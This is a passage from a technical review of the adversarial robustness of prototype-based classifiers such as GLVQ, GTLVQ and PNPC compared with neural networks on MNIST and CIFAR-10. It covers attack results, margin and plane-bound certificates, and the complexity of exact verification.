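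Scaling up may also require too much computation with current methods. Prach and Lampert cite a 2024 study of how ℓ∞ robustness grows with scale, in which Brian Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take far more computation than training the large language models of the time. That estimate assumes 2024 training techniques, and a method that used data more efficiently would lower it.

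### Whether continuity is the obstacle

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the continuity of neural networks, rather than to the data or the training method. They argue that a network computes a continuous function, whose output can't jump, while a robust and accurate classifier may need jumps. They prove that on some domains with holes, a decision boundary can be easy to describe piece by piece even though no single continuous function describes all of it. They suggest training separate networks for different regions of the input space.

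The nearest-class construction limits this argument. With two classes, one can classify a point by the sign of the difference between its distances to each class. Those distances vary continuously, so their difference is continuous everywhere, and on separated data the resulting classifier is perfectly accurate and robust. Continuity can therefore be an obstacle in principle only where classes are not separated. Barati and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that robust and accurate boundaries generally lack a continuous description.

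## Prototype classifiers against convolutional networks on handwritten digits

The nearest-class construction of Yang and colleagues is robust because it compares an input with every possible member of each class. A prototype classifier compares the input with a limited number of learned prototypes, so it may keep only some of that robustness. Researchers had long described prototype classifiers as robust, but Saralajew and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had actively studied the claim for learning vector quantization. They tested three versions of the method on MNIST. Their study predates AutoAttack, and later tests have changed how some of its results should be interpreted.

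### Points, stretched spaces and flat subspaces

GLVQ trains its prototypes by reducing the relative distance μ = (d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻). If w⁺ and w⁻ are the closest right-class and wrong-class prototypes to a training image x, each gradient step pulls w⁺ toward the image and pushes w⁻ away:

$$\Delta w^+ \propto \frac{d^-}{(d^++d^-)^2}\,(x-w^+),\qquad \Delta w^- \propto -\frac{d^+}{(d^++d^-)^2}\,(x-w^-).$$

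An image that almost coincides with the nearest prototype of its own class barely moves that prototype or the nearest one of another class. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) explains that the difference is divided by d⁺ + d⁻ because minimizing the difference alone can make training unstable.

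The reason to expect robustness from this training is the hypothesis margin. It is the largest distance r such that moving every prototype by less than r, in any direction, cannot change the answer for a given input. In the worst case, the right prototype moves directly away from the input and the wrong one moves directly toward it, so the gap between the two distances shrinks by 2r. For a correctly classified input, the margin is therefore

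$$m(x)=\tfrac12\big(\|x-w^-\|-\|x-w^+\|\big),$$

with ordinary distances instead of squared ones. An input at distance 3 from the right prototype and 5 from the wrong one has a margin of 1.

The hypothesis margin is how far the prototypes can move without changing the classification, while the minimal perturbation is the smallest change to the input that changes it. The 2020 paper proved that the margin is never larger than the minimal perturbation if both are measured with the same distance. Since d⁻ − d⁺ equals 2m(x) times the sum of the two ordinary distances, reducing μ tends to enlarge the margin m(x).

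Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) learns a linear map Ω along with the prototypes, applies it to both the image and the prototype, and measures the distance afterwards:

$$d_\Omega(x,w)=\|\Omega x-\Omega w\|^2.$$

The map can give more weight to combinations of pixels that help tell digits apart and less to the rest. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* that such a map works like a fully connected network layer with no bias and no nonlinearity. GMLVQ is thus a first small step from comparing pixels towards comparing neural network embeddings.

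Generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) keeps the ordinary distance but turns each prototype into a flat subspace, the set of all points w + Wθ, where the columns of W are 12 learned directions and θ can be any list of 12 numbers. The distance from an image to the prototype is the distance to the closest point in this set. For a prototype of a 4, the directions can cover some of the variation in slant and stroke width, so the classifier in effect compares the image with the best-fitting 4.

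### Nine attacks on eight classifiers

Saralajew and colleagues trained two sizes of each prototype model, one with a single prototype per class and one with about a million parameters. They compared these with an ordinary convolutional network, which had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and with the published MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. None of the prototype models saw attacked images during training.

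Five of the nine attacks use gradients: FGSM, its ℓ2 version FGM, two attacks that take repeated small steps (BIM and MIM), and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the nearest decision boundary. The other four are Gaussian blur, salt-and-pepper noise, the Boundary attack and the Pointwise attack. The Pointwise attack adds black and white dots until the label changes, then restores pixels one by one as long as the label stays wrong.

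All 10,000 test images were attacked with the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks. For each image and distance, the worst case is the smallest successful change that any attack found. The table gives the accuracy that remains in the worst case:

| Classifier | Prototypes per class | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ0 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 99% | 50% | 0% | 73% |
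| Mądry's network | – | 99% | 52% | 93% | 1% |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 49% | 2% | 64% |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 68% | 5% | 79% |
| GMLVQ | 1 | 88% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| GMLVQ | 49 | 93% | 3% | 0% | 18% |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95% | 68% | 3% | 80% |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97% | 77% | 4% | 85% |

The larger GLVQ and GTLVQ models are more robust than both networks under ℓ2 and ℓ0, but Mądry's network is by far the most robust model under ℓ∞.

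The prototype models make three to five times as many mistakes as the ordinary network on unaltered digits, which lowers their scores in these figures. Of the images each model classifies correctly when unaltered, the larger GLVQ still gets 72% right under changes of ℓ2 size 1.5 and the larger GTLVQ 79%, compared with 51% for the ordinary network. The robustness curves of GLVQ and the ordinary network must therefore cross somewhere between 0 and 1.5, so the network is the better choice for someone who expects very small changes or none.

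### The Boundary attack and Mądry's network

The result for Mądry's network under ℓ2 depends almost entirely on one attack. Here are the same ℓ2 results at 1.5, split by type of attack:

| Classifier | Strongest gradient attack | Boundary attack | All ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 50% | 76% | 50% |
| Mądry's network | 94% | 52% | 52% |
| GLVQ, 128 per class | 68% | 76% | 68% |
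| GTLVQ, 10 per class | 77% | 86% | 77% |

Mądry's network would have come first by 17 points if the comparison had used only gradient attacks, but the gradient-free Boundary attack puts it 25 points behind GTLVQ. This discrepancy indicates a problem with the network's gradients, according to the check that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that the first layer of an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network learns filters that output zero unless a pixel is brighter than about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker limited to 0.3 can't activate these filters. An ℓ2 attacker can, by brightening a few pixels a lot, but the filters' output is flat below the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to brighten. With ℓ2 perturbations of size 2, their network's accuracy was 78% under PGD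 but 14% under the gradient-free Boundary attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found that networks with such filters were weak against gradient-free attacks.

The 52% is still too high. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already attacked the same downloaded network and reduced its accuracy to 35% at the same threshold. Their Boundary attack alone reduced it to 37%. They also reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 8%, but it was a different ordinary network, so stronger attacks may explain only part of the difference from 50%.

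GLVQ's figure has held up better. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) computed an exact robust accuracy of 69.7% for a later GLVQ model at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. The 68% from 2019 is therefore unlikely to have been inflated by weak attacks, and GLVQ's lead over these two networks was probably larger than it seemed.

The bigger problem is that one of the networks in the comparison had no robust training and the other was trained for a different distance. Tramèr and Boneh also trained a network against ℓ2 attacks. It had 98.5% clean accuracy and correctly classified 71.8% of 1,000 test images under all their attacks at an ℓ2 size of 2. The later GLVQ model has an exact robust accuracy of 53.5% at that size. The network's 71.8% is an upper bound, but a better attack would have to make it misclassify another 18% of the images to bring it down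 to the GLVQ model's level.

Another strong competitor was a model that learns to generate images of each digit. To classify an input, it searches for the generated image that fits best and picks that image's digit. Its accuracy was 99% on clean images and 80% under adversarial perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 1.5. Schott and colleagues, who built it, acknowledge that the search makes gradients hard to compute, which may have protected the model, although they designed an attack specifically for it.

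GLVQ and GTLVQ seem to have a good deal of ℓ2 robustness without any training on attacked images. The 2019 comparison doesn't show that they are more robust than a network trained to resist the same kind of attack.

### Many small changes, or a few large ones

Under ℓ∞, the threshold of 0.3 is the perturbation size that Mądry's network was trained to resist. At that size, the prototype models appear no more robust than the ordinary network, but the median minimal perturbation is 0.12 for the ordinary network and 0.19 for the larger GLVQ and GTLVQ models. For Mądry's network, it is 0.38. At 0.15, the larger GLVQ and GTLVQ models would each still classify more than half of the images correctly, while the ordinary network would classify less than half correctly.

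An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 also allows much larger changes than an ℓ2 limit of 1.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, and a model that measures closeness in ℓ2 has no particular defence against such a change. In later tests, GLVQ models built on ℓ∞ distance kept about 81% accuracy at a limit of 0.3, so the collapse isn't inherent to prototype models.

The ℓ∞ test at 0.3 is easier on MNIST than it sounds, because almost every pixel is close to black or white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 undoes most changes of 0.3. Schott and colleagues added this rounding to an ordinary convolutional network, which raised its accuracy on this test from 0% to 64%. Its accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations was only 3%.

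The ℓ0 results are the most lopsided and probably the least reliable. Changing a median of four pixels was enough to fool Mądry's network, compared with 19 for the ordinary network and 35 for the larger GTLVQ. Schott and colleagues also found Mądry's network the weakest under ℓ0, with the same median of four pixels.

The ℓ0 scores of 79% for GLVQ and 85% for GTLVQ could be far too high. Only two attacks tested ℓ0 robustness, and the stronger, the Pointwise attack, starts from random noise, so repeating it can find smaller changes. When Schott and colleagues ran it ten times per image, their ordinary network kept 19% accuracy at 12 pixels, compared with 73% for the ordinary network in the 2019 study. A nearest-neighbour classifier, a close relative of GLVQ, kept only 34%.

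### Why the learned map fails

GMLVQ also enlarges a hypothesis margin, but it was the least robust model under ℓ2 attacks. Even FGM, which moves only along a single gradient direction, reduced the larger version's accuracy to 15%. Saralajew and colleagues explain that GMLVQ enlarges the margin in the space that Ω produces, while the attacker works in the original pixel space.

A two-pixel example shows how they can differ. Suppose the right prototype is (0, 0), the wrong one is (0.2, 2) and the image is (0, 0.5). In ordinary ℓ2 distance, μ is −0.80 and the hypothesis margin is 0.51. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is also about 0.51.

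Now let Ω multiply the first value by 10 and the second by 0. The relative distance improves to −1, the best possible value, and the margin in the stretched space rises to 1. But the attacker now needs to change only the first value, by 0.1, so the model is five times as easy to attack even though its loss has improved.

Ω reduces robustness because it treats directions very unevenly. The factor of 10 alone would not, because multiplying all distances by the same number changes neither μ nor the predicted class. Training can produce this unevenness because it often helps accuracy. If the second value varies a lot within each class, ignoring it brings the images closer to their prototypes. With one prototype per class, GMLVQ has 88% clean accuracy and GLVQ 83%. The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues shows the same trade-off, with small but informative features that raise accuracy and are easy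 to overwrite.

GTLVQ also ignores some directions, since moving an image along any of a prototype's 12 directions doesn't change its distance to that prototype. But it doesn't magnify movement in other directions. Moving an image by 0.1 changes its distance to a flat subspace by at most 0.1, so GTLVQ's margins are also margins in pixel space.

*Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives independent support that does not depend on the choice of attack, because it reports exact minimal perturbations for nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST with different linear maps. With plain ℓ2 distance, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 1.5 was 48%. Three of four standard methods of learning the map reduced this to zero. The fourth reduced it to 16%, while noticeably improving clean accuracy, from 96.7% to 97.5%.

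They also showed that a learned map need not be fragile. Their own method chooses the map to enlarge a lower bound on the minimal perturbation, measured in the original pixels. It reached 97.6% clean accuracy and 54.5% robust accuracy, both higher than with plain ℓ2 distance. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) takes a similar approach, enlarging the region around each training example in which its nearest neighbour keeps the same label.

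Saralajew and colleagues had suggested a different remedy, a penalty that stops Ω from collapsing directions, but the calculation was too unstable for them to train a suitable model on MNIST. In the 2020 follow-up, they argued that GMLVQ might only seem fragile because the tests use ℓp distances, while it should resist attacks whose size is measured after applying Ω. This is true, but it doesn't help much in practice. An attacker changes the pixels and a person sees them, so a change that is tiny in pixels but large after applying Ω is still a threat.

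### More prototypes

Going from 1 to 128 prototypes per class raised GLVQ's clean accuracy by 12 points and its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 by 19. The share of its correct answers that stayed correct under attack also rose, from 59% to 72%, so fewer clean mistakes can't explain all of the gain in robust accuracy. GTLVQ gained less when it went from 1 to 10 prototypes, with increases of 2 points in clean accuracy and 9 in robust accuracy.

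Saralajew and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The images of one digit form a curved sheet in pixel space, which a single point describes badly. Many points can trace the sheet, and a flat subspace already follows it in 12 directions. The results fit this explanation rather well, since GTLVQ with one prototype per class matches the accuracy of GLVQ with 128, both on clean images and under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, with about a tenth as many parameters.

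They also take the gains as evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. The two did rise together within GLVQ and within GTLVQ, but two sizes of each model are weak evidence for a trend. With one prototype per class, moving from GLVQ to GMLVQ raised clean accuracy by 5 points but lowered robust accuracy by 46 points. Whether the two conflict seems to depend on how a model gains its accuracy.

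Pixel distance classifies photographs poorly even with many prototypes. The GLVQ model that Voráček and Hein examined on CIFAR-10 had 128 prototypes per class but only 48.6% clean accuracy. A deep network can transform the images before they are compared with the prototypes, but this brings back the problem of a learned map in a much more complicated form.

### Mixtures of digits

Many of the adversarial examples for GLVQ and GTLVQ looked like a blend of the original digit and another one. To fool GLVQ on a 4, the Pointwise attack had to add something like the horizontal bar of a 2, and to fool GTLVQ, it had to close the top of the 4 into the ring of a 9. The changes that fooled the other models looked less like parts of digits.

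For GLVQ this follows from the geometry. The boundary between two prototypes is flat, and the shortest way across it runs parallel to the line from one prototype to the other. If no other prototype gets in the way, the smallest adversarial example in ℓ2 is

$$x'=x+t\,(w^--w^+),\qquad t=\frac{d^--d^+}{2\,\|w^--w^+\|^2}.$$

The attack fades out strokes that only the right prototype has and fades in strokes that only the wrong one has. If the image is identical to its prototype, t is ½ and the adversarial example is the average of the two prototypes. Attacks on a convolutional network are not constrained in this way, and the direction that changes the network's output fastest may have no recognizable shape.

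The researchers published only ten images for each model, used a different attack on each image, and judged the results by eye. However, others saw the same thing in related models. Schott and colleagues describe some adversarial examples for a nearest-neighbour classifier as interpolations between two numbers. Those for Mądry's network had clearly visible changes that made little sense as digits. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports the same contrast between nearest neighbours and a robust network.

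The robust accuracies assume that altering an image doesn't change its correct label. But if an attacker has to turn a 4 halfway into a 9 before GLVQ answers "9", some people might give that answer too. Some of the failures recorded for GLVQ and GTLVQ may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous digits. Finding out how many would require people to label the altered images.

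## Exact robustness guarantees for nearest prototype classifiers

The attacks on GLVQ and GTLVQ gave only upper bounds on their robust accuracy. Robustness guarantees can also be proved for nearest prototype classifiers, because their predictions depend only on the distances to a limited number of prototypes. In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues used those distances to certify robustness with almost no extra computation. Voráček and Hein later computed the minimal perturbation exactly, which changed how prototype models compare with neural networks.

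### A proof from the triangle inequality

Suppose an image z is classified correctly. Let D⁺ and D⁻ be its distances (not squared) to w⁺ and w⁻, the closest prototypes from the correct class and from any other class, respectively. Suppose an attacker then changes z into an image x at distance r from z.

By the triangle inequality, a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. So x can be at most r farther from w⁺ than z was, and at most r closer to any wrong-class prototype w:

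$$d(x,w^+)\le D^++r,\qquad d(x,w)\ge D^--r .$$

The image x therefore stays closer to w⁺ than to every wrong-class prototype as long as D⁺ + r is less than D⁻ − r, which means

$$r<\tfrac12\,(D^--D^+).$$

The right-hand side is the hypothesis margin, so no change smaller than the margin can alter the answer.

The proof only requires the distance to satisfy the triangle inequality, so it also covers the stretched distance of GMLVQ and the flat subspaces of GTLVQ, provided that the change is measured with the classifier's own distance. The certificate takes almost no extra computation because the classifier has to compute D⁺ and D⁻ anyway.

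Saralajew and colleagues suggested using the margin to screen inputs as they arrive. If an input's margin is above ε, no perturbation of size ε or less can have changed its classification, so the system can accept the answer. Rejecting all other inputs stops every successful attack up to that size. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, this rule also rejected about 20% of the unaltered test images. Most of the rejected 9s were close to a prototype of a 4.

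A prototype classifier's guarantee is useful only if training gives it large margins. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a probabilistic relative of GLVQ, which adds up the contributions of all prototypes and uses the cross-entropy loss common in neural networks. Its clean accuracy on MNIST was 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for GLVQ, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 0% with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3. GLVQ had a certified accuracy of 79.4% at the same perturbation size.

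### The plane between two prototypes

The margin can be far too pessimistic because it is calculated as if a change could move the image directly away from w⁺ and directly toward w⁻ at the same time. This is possible only if the image lies on the straight line between them.

Voráček and Hein use the shape of the boundary instead. With ℓ2 distance, a point x is on the boundary between the two prototypes if its squared distances to them are equal. When we expand both squares, the term ‖x‖² cancels and leaves a linear equation:

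$$\langle x,\;w^--w^+\rangle=\tfrac12\big(\|w^-\|^2-\|w^+\|^2\big).$$

This is the equation of a plane, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and the distance from z to it is

$$\rho=\frac{(D^-)^2-(D^+)^2}{2\,\|w^--w^+\|}.$$

For example, let the input be (1, 1), the right prototype (0, 0) and the wrong one (4, 0). The two distances are √2 ≈ 1.41 and √10 ≈ 3.16, so the margin, which is half their difference, is 0.87. The formula gives (10 − 2)/8 = 1. This is the exact distance to the boundary, because the boundary is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes and the input is one unit to its left.

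The numerator factors into (D⁻ − D⁺)(D⁻ + D⁺), so ρ equals the margin multiplied by

$$\frac{D^++D^-}{\|w^--w^+\|}.$$

This factor is never below 1, again by the triangle inequality, and it grows as the image moves away from both prototypes. If the input in the example is (1, 10), the margin drops to 0.20 but the distance to the boundary is still 1. Real images tend to be like this case, because they differ from both prototypes in many ways that favour neither class. On an MNIST model with 4,000 prototypes, Voráček and Hein found an average margin of 0.39 and an average plane bound of 1.86, almost five times as large.

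As with any linear classifier, measuring the attack with a different distance changes only the denominator. For an ℓ∞ attack, the denominator uses the ℓ1 distance between the prototypes, and for an ℓ1 attack it uses their ℓ∞ distance. The margin can't be adapted this way, so Saralajew and colleagues had to convert it with a general inequality. On MNIST, the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides the margin by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, so an ℓ2 margin of 1.5 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ attacks smaller than about 0.054.

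### Several prototypes and valid pixels

If each class has several prototypes, crossing one plane may not cause an error, because the classifier is wrong only if some wrong-class prototype is closer to the input than every right-class prototype.

Suppose we add a second right-class prototype at (3, 2) to the example with input (1, 1). The attacker's best target was (2, 1), but that point is now closer to (3, 2) than to the wrong-class prototype at (4, 0). The attacker now has to cross two planes, which are 1 and 1.12 away from the input. The nearest point on or beyond both planes is (2, 0.25), at a distance of 1.25. The distance to either plane alone is therefore a valid lower bound but not the exact value.

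In general, Voráček and Hein solve the following problem for each wrong-class prototype w_j and take the smallest result:

$$\min_x\|x-z\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-w_j\|\le\|x-w_i\|\ \text{for every right-class } w_i,\quad 0\le x_k\le 1\ \text{for every pixel } k.$$

With ℓ2 distance in the classifier, every condition is linear, so standard optimization software finds the exact minimum.

The last condition keeps pixel values within the valid range. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black and can't get darker, but the shortest route to a plane would usually darken some of them. Excluding these impossible images raised the average plane bound from 1.86 to 1.96, compared with an exact average of 1.99.

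The MNIST model has 400 prototypes per class, so each image has 3,600 wrong-class prototypes. Voráček and Hein first check whether the nearest point on the closest plane is misclassified. If it is, the lower bound is already exact, as it was for 33% of the correctly classified images. For the other images, they skip every prototype whose plane is farther away than the best adversarial example found so far. They solved fewer than two optimization problems per image on average, and the exact ℓ2 result took about half a second. Lower bounds for all 10,000 test images took 33 seconds.

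### Which distances allow an exact answer

The method depends on the cancellation of ‖x‖², which happens only with ℓ2 distance. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard the exact calculation is for each combination of the classifier's distance and the attacker's, with several prototypes per class and valid pixels:

| Distance in the classifier | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | tractable |
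| ℓ2 | tractable | tractable | tractable |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of famously difficult problems quickly. With ℓ1 distance, the attacker may have to choose which pixels to change. Voráček and Hein show that this choice can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. With ℓ∞ distance, the difficulty comes from having several prototypes per class. The calculation for a single pair is still fast, so useful lower bounds are available.

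Exact certification is hard for neural networks too. In a standard ReLU network, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. An exact verifier may have to consider a huge number of combinations of active and inactive units, and the general problem is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Practical verifiers therefore give somewhat loose bounds. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested four small MNIST networks with certified training at a perturbation size of 0.2. Its best certified accuracies were still 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points below the accuracy under PGD attack.

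Verifiers can also be very slow. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a baseline verifier based on semidefinite programming averaged 156 to 318 minutes per MNIST image, depending on the perturbation size. A cascade of faster checks cut this to between 84 and 170 minutes.

A much quicker approach is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant L. If F_y is the highest class score and F_j the second highest, no ℓ2 change smaller than

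$$\frac{F_y-F_j}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the answer. Brau and colleagues point out that this takes only one pass through the network. The usual estimate of L multiplies the constants of all the layers, which often gives far too large a number and therefore a very small certificate.

The hypothesis margin is a certificate of the same kind, where each class's score is the negative of the distance to its closest prototype. The plane bound is tighter because it accounts for how the distances to the two prototypes change together.

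### MNIST results under ℓ2

Voráček and Hein's model, PNPC, is a nearest prototype classifier trained on the sharper bound. Training maximizes a provable lower bound on the area under the robust-accuracy curve for the training images, up to a cap R. The cap prevents a few images with very large margins from making up for many with small ones. Misclassified images count as having a negative distance to the boundary, so they also influence training.

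The table compares PNPC with other models at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.58. For the prototype and nearest-neighbour models, the proven accuracy and the upper bound are equal because the calculation is exact.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Proven robust accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Nearest neighbour, all training images | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
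| GloRo network | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| Network with orthogonal convolutions | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| Network with local Lipschitz bounds | 96.3% | 55.8% | 78.2% |
| BCP network | 92.4% | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| CAP network | 88.1% | 44.5% | 67.9% |

GloRo, which limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network during training, is the best deterministic neural method in the comparison. PNPC's proven accuracy is 10 points higher, which makes it the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee at this size.

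However, PNPC may not be more robust than GloRo. GloRo's true robust accuracy is between 62.8% and 81.9%, and PNPC's 73.0% lies inside that range. The same is true of the next two networks. Only BCP and CAP are certain to be less robust than PNPC, because their upper bounds are below 73.0%.

Voráček and Hein had to train the network with orthogonal convolutions themselves, because its developers had not tested it on MNIST at this size. They tried 20 settings and reported the best result from any point in training, which favours the network. But they padded the images to fit an architecture made for CIFAR-10, and they say this was probably not the best way to adapt it.

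PNPC's clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than GLVQ's, and its robust accuracy is 5.9 points higher. Some of the difference may come from PNPC having more prototypes per class, 400 compared with GLVQ's 256.

### The GLVQ model with two scores

In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues used the hypothesis margin to certify the same GLVQ model on the same test images. For perturbations up to 1.58, they could prove a robust accuracy of only 34.4%, about half the exact value of 67.1%.

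The loose bound also changed the ranking. In the 2020 comparison, the CAP network appeared to be 10 points ahead of GLVQ, with 44.5% against 34.4%. The exact result puts GLVQ almost 23 points ahead in proven accuracy. Attacks reduced CAP's accuracy to 67.9%, so it could still be more robust than GLVQ, but by less than a point. GTLVQ had a proven accuracy of 44.7% in the same comparison. Its exact figure is unknown, so its advantage over GLVQ may also come from the loose bound.

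Certificates for neural networks can be misleading in the same way. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) trained an MNIST network called CRM and certified it with two estimates of its Lipschitz constants. The simple estimate proved barely 1% of the images robust at 1.58, while the improved one proved 63.4%. A low certified score can therefore mean that the classifier is fragile or that the proof is weak, and an attack can help distinguish the two. PGD left CRM with 88.0% accuracy, so much of the gap between 63.4% and 88.0% may still come from the proof, though a stronger attack would probably lower the 88.0%.

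### Networks published since PNPC

CRM has the highest certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 1.58 among the deterministic neural methods compared here, at 63.4%, only 0.6 points above GloRo. PNPC therefore still appears to lead at this size as of the end of 2026.

One reason may be that few researchers still compete on this test. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best deterministic ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but includes no tests on MNIST. Its networks are far larger than CRM and have tighter Lipschitz bounds, so they might well beat PNPC if trained on MNIST for perturbations of this size.

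The comparison with randomized smoothing is more mixed. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) lists certified accuracies for several smoothing methods on MNIST. The best earlier method in its table, DRT, has 83% at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.5 and 48% at 2, while PNPC has 75.5% and 56.1%.

The rows of that table probably combine results from several networks. For the method SmoothMix, the table gives 82% at 1.5 and 45% at 2. In Voráček and Hein's comparison, these scores come from two networks with different amounts of noise, and the one that scores 81.8% at 1.5 scores 0% at 2. PNPC's figures come from a single model and are certain, while smoothing certificates hold only with high probability.

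The 2025 paper's own method scores 95% at a size of 2, but this result is not comparable because the paper measures the size of the certified region by a quantity called ALM, which matches the ordinary ℓ2 radius only if the noise is the same in every direction. The method uses uneven noise, so the 95% does not guarantee robustness to every ℓ2 change of that size.

For small perturbations, PNPC and neural networks have almost the same guaranteed accuracy. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.3, PNPC has an exact robust accuracy of 95.6%. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports 95.7% as the best certified result for a network, and 95.4% with a certifier that it proves correct.

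Even these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) found that allowing for rounding lowered the 95.4% to between 95.2% and 95.3%. The effect is small, but in principle the exact figures for prototypes need the same kind of correction.

### ℓ∞ and several distances at once

Under ℓ∞, neural networks are clearly ahead. The prototype models in this table use ℓ∞ distance, and the scores at each size are proven:

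| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 0.1 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 94.7% | 91.2% | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| GLVQ | 96.3% | 93.5% | 80.8% | 61.3% |
| Network of ℓ∞-distance units | 98.6% | – | 93.1% | – |
| CROWN-IBP network | 98.2% | – | 93.0% | 87.4% |

The networks are more robust than PNPC and GLVQ, and weak proofs can't explain the gap. At a perturbation size of 0.3, AutoAttack reduced PNPC's accuracy to 78.9% and GLVQ's to 81.0%, within 0.3 points of their proven scores. These are upper bounds on their robust accuracy, and both are far below the 93% proven for the networks. Each unit in one of the two best networks computes an ℓ∞ distance to a learned point, so the networks' advantage over PNPC may come from having many layers rather than from avoiding distances.

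GLVQ is better than PNPC at 0.1 and 0.3 but worse at 0.4, so their robustness curves cross as well.

More recent work has not changed the ranking. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) carefully tuned several methods for training certified networks on MNIST, for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. An old, basic method did about as well as two newer ones, which suggests that this family of methods has reached its limit on the benchmark.

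The ℓ2 version of PNPC does well when one classifier has to resist several kinds of change. Voráček and Hein let the attacker choose between an ℓ1 change of 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.3 and an ℓ∞ change of 0.1. PNPC's exact robust accuracy was 85.8%. For the MMR-UNIV network, which is trained for this kind of robustness, the proven lower bound was 79.2% and the upper bound was 87.6%. PNPC's accuracy was the same under the ℓ∞ attack alone, so the other two options did not help the attacker.

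### Photographs

On CIFAR-10, PNPC's clean accuracy is 49.2%, barely higher than GLVQ's 48.6%. For perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 36/255 (about 0.14), their exact robust accuracies are 41.9% and 41.5%. Hu and colleagues certify a robust accuracy of 73.2% at this size, with 85.0% clean accuracy. When they add synthetic training images, certified robust accuracy is 81.7% and clean accuracy is 92.7%.

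The prototype models do badly mainly because they are inaccurate rather than unusually fragile. GLVQ retains 85% of its correct answers at this size, close to the 86% and 88% that the two LipNeXt networks provably retain. A more accurate way of comparing images might therefore make prototypes competitive, if it did not reduce this stability.

In a 2020 comparison under ℓ∞ at 8/255, the margin gave a GLVQ model a certified accuracy of 20.4%, while a network reached 32.0%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks with limited Lipschitz constants as the undisputed leaders on that test.

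### Prototypes with a perceptual distance

Voráček and Hein tried to solve the accuracy problem by replacing pixel distance with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. LPIPS passes both images through a fixed neural network, in this case AlexNet, and compares the activations in several layers. It first scales the activations at each position to a standard length. The result is an ordinary ℓ2 distance between two long vectors, φ(x) and φ(y):

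$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,y)=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\|_2 .$$

Because this is an ℓ2 distance, the boundary between two prototypes is flat in the space of these vectors, and the plane bound applies there. But only some vectors can come from an image. Voráček and Hein could not describe that set exactly, but they made the certificates much larger by using two of its properties, the fixed lengths and the absence of negative values. The certificates are still lower bounds, because the calculation allows some vectors that no image produces.

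The prototypes are also vectors in this space and need not correspond to any image, so a person may not be able to view one as they can a GLVQ prototype of a digit. The model therefore loses part of what makes prototype classifiers interpretable.

The LPIPS model has 80.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, over 30 points more than the pixel-based models. At the LPIPS distance used in the comparison, it has 40.5% certified accuracy and 70.3% accuracy under an attack designed for LPIPS. Voráček and Hein compared it with a ResNet-50 that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi had trained adversarially for the same threat. That network had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under attack.

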